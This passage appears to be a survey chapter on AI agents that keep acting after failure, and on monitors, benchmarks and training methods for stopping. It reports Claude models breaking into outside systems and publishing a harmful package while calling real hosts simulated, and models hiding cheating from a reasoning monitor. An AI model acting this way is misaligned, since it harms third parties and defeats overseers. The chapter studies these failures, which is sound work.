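An agent might keep trying for too long because it doesn't understand its results. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this by asking agents what they thought of each result. The agents answered questions that required two facts, using a tool that searched ten paragraphs, and could take up to eight actions per question. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph about something else. Sometimes it failed throughout, and sometimes it recovered after one, two or three failures, so stopping at the first failure was not always right.

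After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation that the agent never saw, whether the result was useful or useless. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to give an answer, each doing so on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292.

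The agents' expectations don't explain this well. On a further copy, the researchers asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. At 595 points where Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering, it answered only 32 times.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to know what prompts an agent to stop when it does. An agent that gives up at step six whatever happens can look responsive to failure, because failures pile up as time passes. They therefore compared agents at the same step t:

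Δ = P(answers at t | every result so far judged useless) − P(answers at t | latest judged useless, an earlier one useful)

Δ should be positive for an agent that stops because useless results have accumulated, and it is zero for one that stops based on elapsed time. For the four open models without help, Δ ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative value isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that found something useful earlier may have good reason to answer. But a separate analysis that allowed for this found that each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02 in the three smaller models.

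Giving the agents extra instructions or information mostly changed when they stopped, but not their reasons for stopping. Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it give up before seeing any genuine result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. A written instruction to stop after five useless results had at most a partial effect. Showing the three smaller models a running count of useless results did not make them use the count to decide when to stop.

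The researchers then had the harness enforce the rule. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, it could only answer. The table gives average success across all patterns of failure and recovery.

| Model | No help | Told the budget | Enforced stop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
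| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Agents that were told their budget succeeded about as often as those with the enforced stop, and Qwen2.5-7B succeeded much more often. But when the researchers doubled the budget, the three smaller models that knew it answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made roughly twice as many calls to a failing tool, without succeeding more often. With the enforced stop, doubling the budget did not change when they answered.

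Newer models do somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one whose unaided decisions to stop partly followed the evidence, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would take effect. When a tool failed permanently, the rule raised the model's success rate from 40% to 51%.

The rule has two weaknesses. Five was a good threshold because the tool never took more than three failures to recover, but with a slower tool the agent could stop just before it recovers. More seriously, stopping in this experiment means answering from memory, not reporting that the search tool is broken. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, it got 114 of 284 questions right and 170 wrong. The scoring treats a wrong answer the same as no answer, so guessing isn't penalized, but a user would usually be better off knowing that the search had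 failed.

### Evidence explained away

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four real incidents with much higher stakes, in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

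Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To see whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each tool result by itself to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the original model had said so in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. This gap somewhat overstates the original's bias, because the copies had to answer the question directly, while the original often didn't address it. The copies also lacked the context that made a simulation plausible.

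In further experiments, Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But like the search agents, the model did not change its behaviour to match, and it acted against outside systems about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

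Reminders of the task's limits also became less effective within a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the transcript ended with a message restating which systems were in scope. With one, two or three turns of its own activity after the message, it stopped in 55%, 45% and 40%. An instruction given at the start of a many-hour run may therefore have little influence by the time it matters, so it would be better for the harness to repeat it just before a risky action.

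Two of the other incidents began when the task had become impossible. In one, the test environment shut down an internal research model's target, and the model went looking for it elsewhere. Anthropic replayed this incident, adding only a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started when the model found the target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was already debating whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The command thus worked better before the model had developed a theory that let it continue.

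In the other case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abort, but the command failed because of an error in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, but in between it continued with the task and broke into an outside company's system. An overseer who looked only at what it did after the first attempt to abort would see over-persistence, even though the model had already rightly decided to stop and the harness had failed to carry out that decision.

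Training may also help. Anthropic built exercises with an impossible task in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, a concern similar to premature handoff. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake and no longer thinks the exercises were particularly to blame for the laziness. A version trained with more of them showed less biased reasoning.

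Newer models were also less likely to take severely harmful actions in a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke these actions, so the figures are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

### How benchmarks score stopping

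A benchmark that contains only impossible tasks rewards an agent for refusing everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the other is the same except for a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail in the request, conflicting records or a tool that fails. The agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. An agent that ignored the content and acted with probability p would get both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

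The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. An agent can also fail by stopping too late. If asked to cancel a flight and book another, it may cancel first and only then notice that the booking instructions contradict each other. Even if it then stops and explains the problem, the user has already lost the original seat.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines an even earlier decision, whether to start a task at all. Its method, FeasiGen, removes the tools that three strong models all used to solve a task. A model must then judge, before starting, whether the task is still possible. The nine models tested wrongly began between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the impossible tasks. A model that declined every task would score 0%, the best possible result, so a second measure is needed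 for possible tasks. The paper reports success on the original tasks, but that also depends on how well a model carries them out. Removing the shared tools also doesn't always make a task impossible. People who checked a sample did not confirm about 6% of the tasks as impossible, and starting one of those may have been reasonable.

| Test | Stopping too late | Stopping too early |
|---|---|---|
| ImpasseBench | Counts calls after the sufficient-evidence point | Counts handoffs before that point or before a retry |
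| AgentAbstain | Fails the pair if the agent acts first and objects later | Fails the pair if the agent refuses the sound task |
| FeasiGen | Counts every impossible task the agent begins | Leaves it to a separate success rate |
| *Judged Useless* | Loses success when the actions run out | Loses success when the tool would have recovered |

ImpasseBench is the only one of the four that measures how late an agent stops relative to the evidence it has seen. AgentAbstain's score is harder to game, but it gives the same mark to an agent that acts one step too soon and one that never notices the problem.

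Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations and found that only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, while 79 counted running out of budget as an ordinary failure. ImpossibleBench, for example, gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so they can pass only by cheating. Letting agents flag a task for a human cut cheating from 54% to 9%. But the benchmark grouped agents that did so with those that tried and failed, so its scores don't show how many recognised that the task was impossible.

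## What monitors can tell an overseer

An overseer who wants to stop or redirect an agent before it uses up its budget has to judge it from an incomplete record of the run. Five kinds of signal are available at that stage, and an agent that is making no progress can look fine on any of them.

| Signal | What it shows | Cost | How futile work can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action counts | Repeats, errors and length | Almost nothing | The agent rewords a hopeless call |
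| Changes in the environment | Whether actions had an effect | Access to the files, pages or records | The agent edits things unrelated to the fault |
| Checked results | Whether an answer fits the data behind it | A check written for each kind of task | The agent correctly adds up incomplete data |
| Stated reasoning | How the agent explains the failure | Reading time or a model call | The agent writes a new explanation for every attempt |
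| Another model's judgment | Whether the run looks sensible to a reader | A model call per check | Each step looks reasonable by itself |

Simple counts miss reworded calls and flag legitimate polling, as the repetition rules did on the ten-step trace. A program can do better by combining many measurements that each take little compute and learning what a normal run looks like.

### An alarm that learns from healthy runs

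*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes such an alarm, built as part of a study of 2,823 recorded runs. (The paper is inconsistent about how many used real tools, giving 770 in one place and all of them in another.) At each step, the software records a numerical representation of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as the tool used and the time taken. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict these measurements one step ahead, so it needs no examples of failure. The prediction error measures how surprising each step is. The whole calculation takes under a millisecond per step.

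Healthy agents also do surprising things now and then, so the alarm adds up the surprise over time. It uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the surprise at step t, scaled so that an ordinary step scores about zero, and κ is a fixed allowance. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold, which Dubey set so that about 5% of healthy runs would trigger it. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, a run might look like this (the numbers are invented):

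| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise z | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The alarm sounds at step 6, although no single step is very surprising. A lone surprise of 3 would raise the sum only to 2.5, and five ordinary steps would then bring it back to zero.

When false alarms were limited to 5% of healthy runs, the alarm detected 71% of failures. This figure comes from simulated measurements, not from the 2,823 recorded runs. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, an alarm with those rates catches 71 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy runs, so about 61% of its alarms are correct. The same calculation gives lower percentages of correct alarms for the results on recorded runs.

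| Test | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged | Correct alarms if 10% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated measurements | 71% | 5% (budget) | 61% |
| Long research tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 5% (budget) | 56% |
| The same tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 5% (budget) | 46% |
| Runs used to compare the alarm with fixed checks | 54% | 17% (measured) | 26% |
| AFTraj-2K, another project's runs | 4.8% | 5% (budget) | 10% |

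The fourth row is probably closest to what an overseer would experience, because it counts the false alarms that actually occurred (11 in 63 healthy runs). In the last row, the alarm did no better than flagging runs at random. Most failed runs in that collection ended within three steps of going wrong, so the sum had no time to build up.

The alarm was best at detecting loops, catching 48% to 100% of them depending on the dataset. It caught at most 20% of cases where the agent retrieved the wrong document, because the agent's behaviour stayed normal. An agent that keeps making plausible edits to the wrong file would probably go undetected for the same reason.

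The alarm also depends on the model used to calibrate it. When Dubey calibrated it on Qwen2.5-7B and used it on Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and did not separate them from failed ones. It worked again after recalibration, so an overseer would have to collect new healthy runs and recalibrate whenever the agent's model changes.

### Checking what the actions achieved

A change in the environment shows that an action had an effect, but not that the effect was useful. A lack of change is also ambiguous. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a shopping agent under a rule that warned it when the page stayed the same. In one run, the warning got the agent out of a useless search loop. In the other, the agent had been selecting product options, which didn't visibly change the page, and the warning made it leave the page and lose its selections.

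Checks on results are more specific. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates a total from the tool results the agent received and another that confirms the agent made every call the task requires. Together they caught 96% of failures in the runs where the alarm caught 54%, and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Dubey designed them after looking at failures in those same runs, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. In that set, the checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs.

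There were no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2.4%. Even at that rate, about 80% of the alarms would be correct if 10% of runs fail. But someone has to know in advance which calls a task needs and how to calculate its answer. A recalculated total can also match a wrong answer when the data is incomplete, as happened with RetryRealistic's monitor.

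Dubey then tested whether these checks helped agents repair their work. The software returned 55 runs with wrong answers to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there. Retrying without any message fixed 16% of the runs. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%, while giving it the details of the error, including the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, fixed only 36%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only telling the agent which check had failed was clearly better than retrying without a message. An overseer who saw only the runs repaired this way might credit the message with all of them, but retrying alone could account for about a third.

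### Asking another model

A second model can read the whole record and consider the user's request, which simple measurements can't do. In Dubey's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It detected all 21 cases where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted content. The alarm caught every corrupted case in the same collection, so the two methods could complement each other.

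Dubey first estimated the value of calling a judge only for suspicious steps by assuming that the judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. On those assumptions, selective judging kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would give. With the measured rates, it kept 43%. The judge's accuracy therefore has to be measured on the runs it will supervise, especially since other judges often attributed failures to harmless steps.

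### Did the intervention fix the failure?

Sentry uses a model to judge whether a correction worked. Sentry runs alongside an agent and examines the agent's latest action and the five steps before it. If the action has an invalid format, Sentry prompts the agent for a valid one. If the agent is looping, stalling or making claims that its observations don't support, Sentry sends it a diagnosis and advice, including lessons from earlier recoveries. A verifier then checks the next ten steps, without seeing the task's score, to judge whether the diagnosed failure has stopped and the agent is making progress again.

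By this measure, agents recovered from 81.7% of 939 detected failures. They recovered most often from invalid actions (92.6%), where the environment only had to accept the new action. They recovered from loops and stalls 64.0% of the time overall and 34.0% of the time on coding tasks.

To measure how many of these agents would have recovered without help, Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs just before Sentry gave advice, then let one copy of each continue with the advice and the other without it. The verifier found recovery in 60.5% of the advised copies and 33.5% of the unaided ones, so more than half of the recoveries after advice would probably have happened anyway. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and lower in 25. The advice therefore improved more than the behaviour the verifier was checking, although it may have harmed some runs.

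Human reviewers agreed with the verifier's judgment of recovery in 81.8% of 99 cases. Sentry stores a lesson after each recovery that the verifier accepts, so it will sometimes learn from a repair that didn't work.

Unneeded advice can do harm too. In a shopping benchmark, an agent earned an average reward of 0.170 on its own, but 0.136 when Sentry intervened without checking whether the agent needed help. In another comparison, keeping a fixed set of lessons permanently in the agent's context lowered the reward from 0.364 to 0.296. False alarms can therefore worsen the agent's results, as well as waste the overseer's time, if each one changes what the agent does.

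### Wink in daily use

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses with its coding agents. Every few steps, a model reads the agent's record in the background and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops and repeated tool failures. When it finds one, the harness adds guidance, which the user doesn't see, to the agent's conversation.

A judge model then reads 15 steps after the guidance and decides whether the misbehaviour has stopped and the agent is making clear progress. It classified 90.9% of the 5,194 runs with one intervention as recovered, and 79.1% of the 5,360 runs with several. In a manual check of a few dozen runs, about 86% of those classified as recovered had in fact recovered.

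These rates have no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues mention that some agents had already recovered by the time the guidance arrived. In their example of recovery, an agent that keeps reading an unchanged file counts as recovered if it doesn't make that exact call again. It could meet that test by reading other files that are just as useless, unless the judge noticed that it was making no progress.

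Two comparisons with unguided agents give a better idea of Wink's effect. In one, the monitor found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched, and in 15.1% when it also gave guidance. In the other, Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic for 15 days. Among those users, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% for the rest. They also used 5.3% fewer tokens per session, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often.

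Those differences are averages over all sessions. In an earlier sample, only about 29% of runs contained misbehaviour, so the differences are consistent with a high recovery rate, but they show that the overall benefit was modest. None of these measures shows whether the finished code was correct.

Ji and colleagues also tested their own version of Wink, using a 9-billion-parameter model as both agent and monitor. It raised the reward on shopping tasks from 0.170 to 0.264, but accuracy on coding tasks fell from 20% to 18%. Meta's results may depend on stronger models.

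Nanda and colleagues read a sample of the runs that did not recover and sorted them by cause.

| Why the agent did not recover | Share |
|---|---|
| It ignored the guidance | 37% |
| It ended the task too early | 22% |
| The editor or a tool was broken | 19% |
| It faced a difficult merge conflict (clashing edits to the same code) | 11% |
| It misjudged its own state | 11% |

Only the first of these clearly means that the agent failed to use the advice. If a tool is broken, even good guidance may not help, and repeated failures are then weak evidence about whether the agent can learn from errors. An agent that ends the task early stops looping, so a monitor that checks only for loops would count it as a success.

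### What a stated diagnosis is worth

An agent can write an explanation that sounds like understanding, such as "The path is wrong because I renamed the folder," without having tested it. In the earlier case of the missing sudo program, the agent acted on an explanation that was wrong.

Even a correct explanation may not affect what the agent does next. The search agents that judged result after result useless usually kept searching. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes an agent that recognised an error in a file task but, instead of checking where the file was, called a listing command with an argument the command doesn't accept.

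A diagnosis is better evidence when the agent tests it, in this case by listing the folder's parent directory. If the listing still shows the old name and the agent keeps its diagnosis, the overseer has good reason to doubt that diagnosis.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because an agent may fix a problem without describing it. Penalising the agent for saying too little would mostly teach it to write more explanations.

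### Penalising what the monitor sees

If a developer penalises whatever a monitor detects, an agent can avoid the penalty by stopping the behaviour or by hiding the signs of it. Training reinforces either one, because the monitor can't tell them apart.

Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intent from the monitor and kept cheating. The researchers recommend against putting such pressure directly on a model's reasoning.

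Suppose a model cheats 100 times before such a penalty, 90 times openly and 10 times without mentioning it in its reasoning. Afterwards it cheats 30 times openly and 30 times without mentioning it. An overseer reading the reasoning would see cheating fall by two thirds, when total cheating had fallen by only 40% and hidden cheating had tripled.

Repetition is a similar target. An agent trained to avoid it might learn to recognise when a call is useless, or just to reword the call or give up sooner. Four recent training methods can help show the difference.

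### Training on an agent's own loops

Chen and colleagues use DeLoop to train an agent on its own repeated calls. Whenever the agent makes a call it has made before and gets the same result, that call becomes a negative example. The next action in that run that differs from it and isn't itself a repeat becomes the positive example. Training then makes the positive action more likely than the negative one in the same situation, regardless of whether the run succeeded.

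The table compares agents before and after training. For AppWorld and ScienceWorld, the training data also included examples from environments other than CodeGym.

| Model and benchmark | Runs with a loop | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CodeGym | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, CodeGym | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 64.9% → 54.5% | 33.6% → 42.5% |
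| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

In the first row, loops nearly disappeared but success hardly changed. The average run fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7 mostly because the agent failed sooner, which saves money but doesn't improve recovery. The larger model solved more tasks, and its gain on ALFWorld is especially good evidence because the training used only CodeGym examples.

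DeLoop changes the agent's choices as well as the visible record. When a harness blocked repeated calls and returned their earlier results, the 8B agent attempted a repeat in 71.3% of tasks before training and 13.6% after. It also became more selective, as the share of its repeats that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%.

The training rule has two weaknesses. If an agent repeats a useless search and then rewords it, the reworded search can become the positive example. And if a server returns the same 503 error twice, the retry becomes a negative example, even though a third call might succeed. Ordinary loop counts would reveal neither problem. A better test would include services that recover after several identical errors and searches that fail however the agent words them. An agent that has learned when to repeat should wait and retry in the first case, and stop in the second.

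### Training that makes agents persist

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *AgentRobustBench*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with typos, confusing duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no runtime errors. They tested it on tasks in which the first tool call always returned an error, such as a timeout, a 503 or a 403. Its success rate was about 41%, compared with 32% for a model trained on clean tasks.

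Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to a greater willingness to retry. Failed cases fell from 808 to 702. Among them, cases in which the model made no further call fell from 380 to about 240, while those in which it made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462.

The scoring favours retrying. An agent gets full credit if it calls the correct tool after the error and none if it stops, even after a permission-denied error. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that diagnoses the error from one that merely persists. To do so, it would need a second version of each task in which the error is permanent and the correct response is to report it. A model that always retries would then fail half of the tasks.

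### Learning the right response to each error

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four models to respond differently to different errors. They used more than 50,000 example runs, about 80% of which contained failures. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries using a list that pairs errors with responses, such as stopping after a 403 and retrying after a 503.

When an error occurs in use, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored examples and applies that example's recovery action. The table shows how much training and lookup each contributed to the share of failures that two of the models recovered from.

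| Model | Untrained | Trained, no lookup | Trained, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |

Both models learned something, but much of the final score came from the stored examples. That may be fine for a user, since looking up the right response is a sensible way to handle a known error. However, the higher score doesn't show that the agent could work out what to do without those examples.

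GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, following guidelines that specified the expected recovery. The scores therefore partly measure how closely agents followed GPT-5's standard for a good response. According to Vuddanti and colleagues, PALADIN also works on previously unseen errors. But for three of the four models, the reported recovery, success and honesty scores for this test match those from the main test, so it is unclear whether these are separate results. A convincing test would use real tools and new errors, switch off the lookup, and check the final state of the environment.

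### Practising recovery from the agent's own errors

Fission-GRPO comes closest to training recovery directly. In ordinary GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails in the same way, training has nothing to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore turn a failed call into a new exercise. A second model, which is given the correct call, writes a realistic error message that doesn't reveal it. The agent then makes several new attempts from that point, and training reinforces the better ones.

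On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 42.75% with ordinary GRPO to 46.75%. The share of runs that succeeded after at least one error rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, while success without any error rose by 1.75. The gain remained when ordinary GRPO received the same number of training updates. On TAU-Bench's retail tasks, success rose from 39.1% to 51.3%.

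Accuracy was 2.75 points lower, at 44.0%, when every error produced the same generic message, which suggests that the content of the error messages mattered during training. The reward combined a valid format, a correct call and a suitable length, with format weighted more heavily than correctness early in training and less heavily later. No part of it rewarded avoiding repeats, so a purely cosmetic improvement is less likely than with DeLoop.

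It is still uncertain how much better the agent became at interpreting errors. The recovery rate covers only runs in which a model made an error, and the two models made different errors, so one may have had easier errors to fix. BFCL also allows up to 20 retries after an error, so persistence could account for some of the gain. An evaluator could test this by starting both models from the same failed calls, allowing each a single further action, and changing only the error message. If Fission-GRPO taught the agent to use error messages, the agent's advantage should shrink when the message is generic, and its next action should change when the message describes a different fault.
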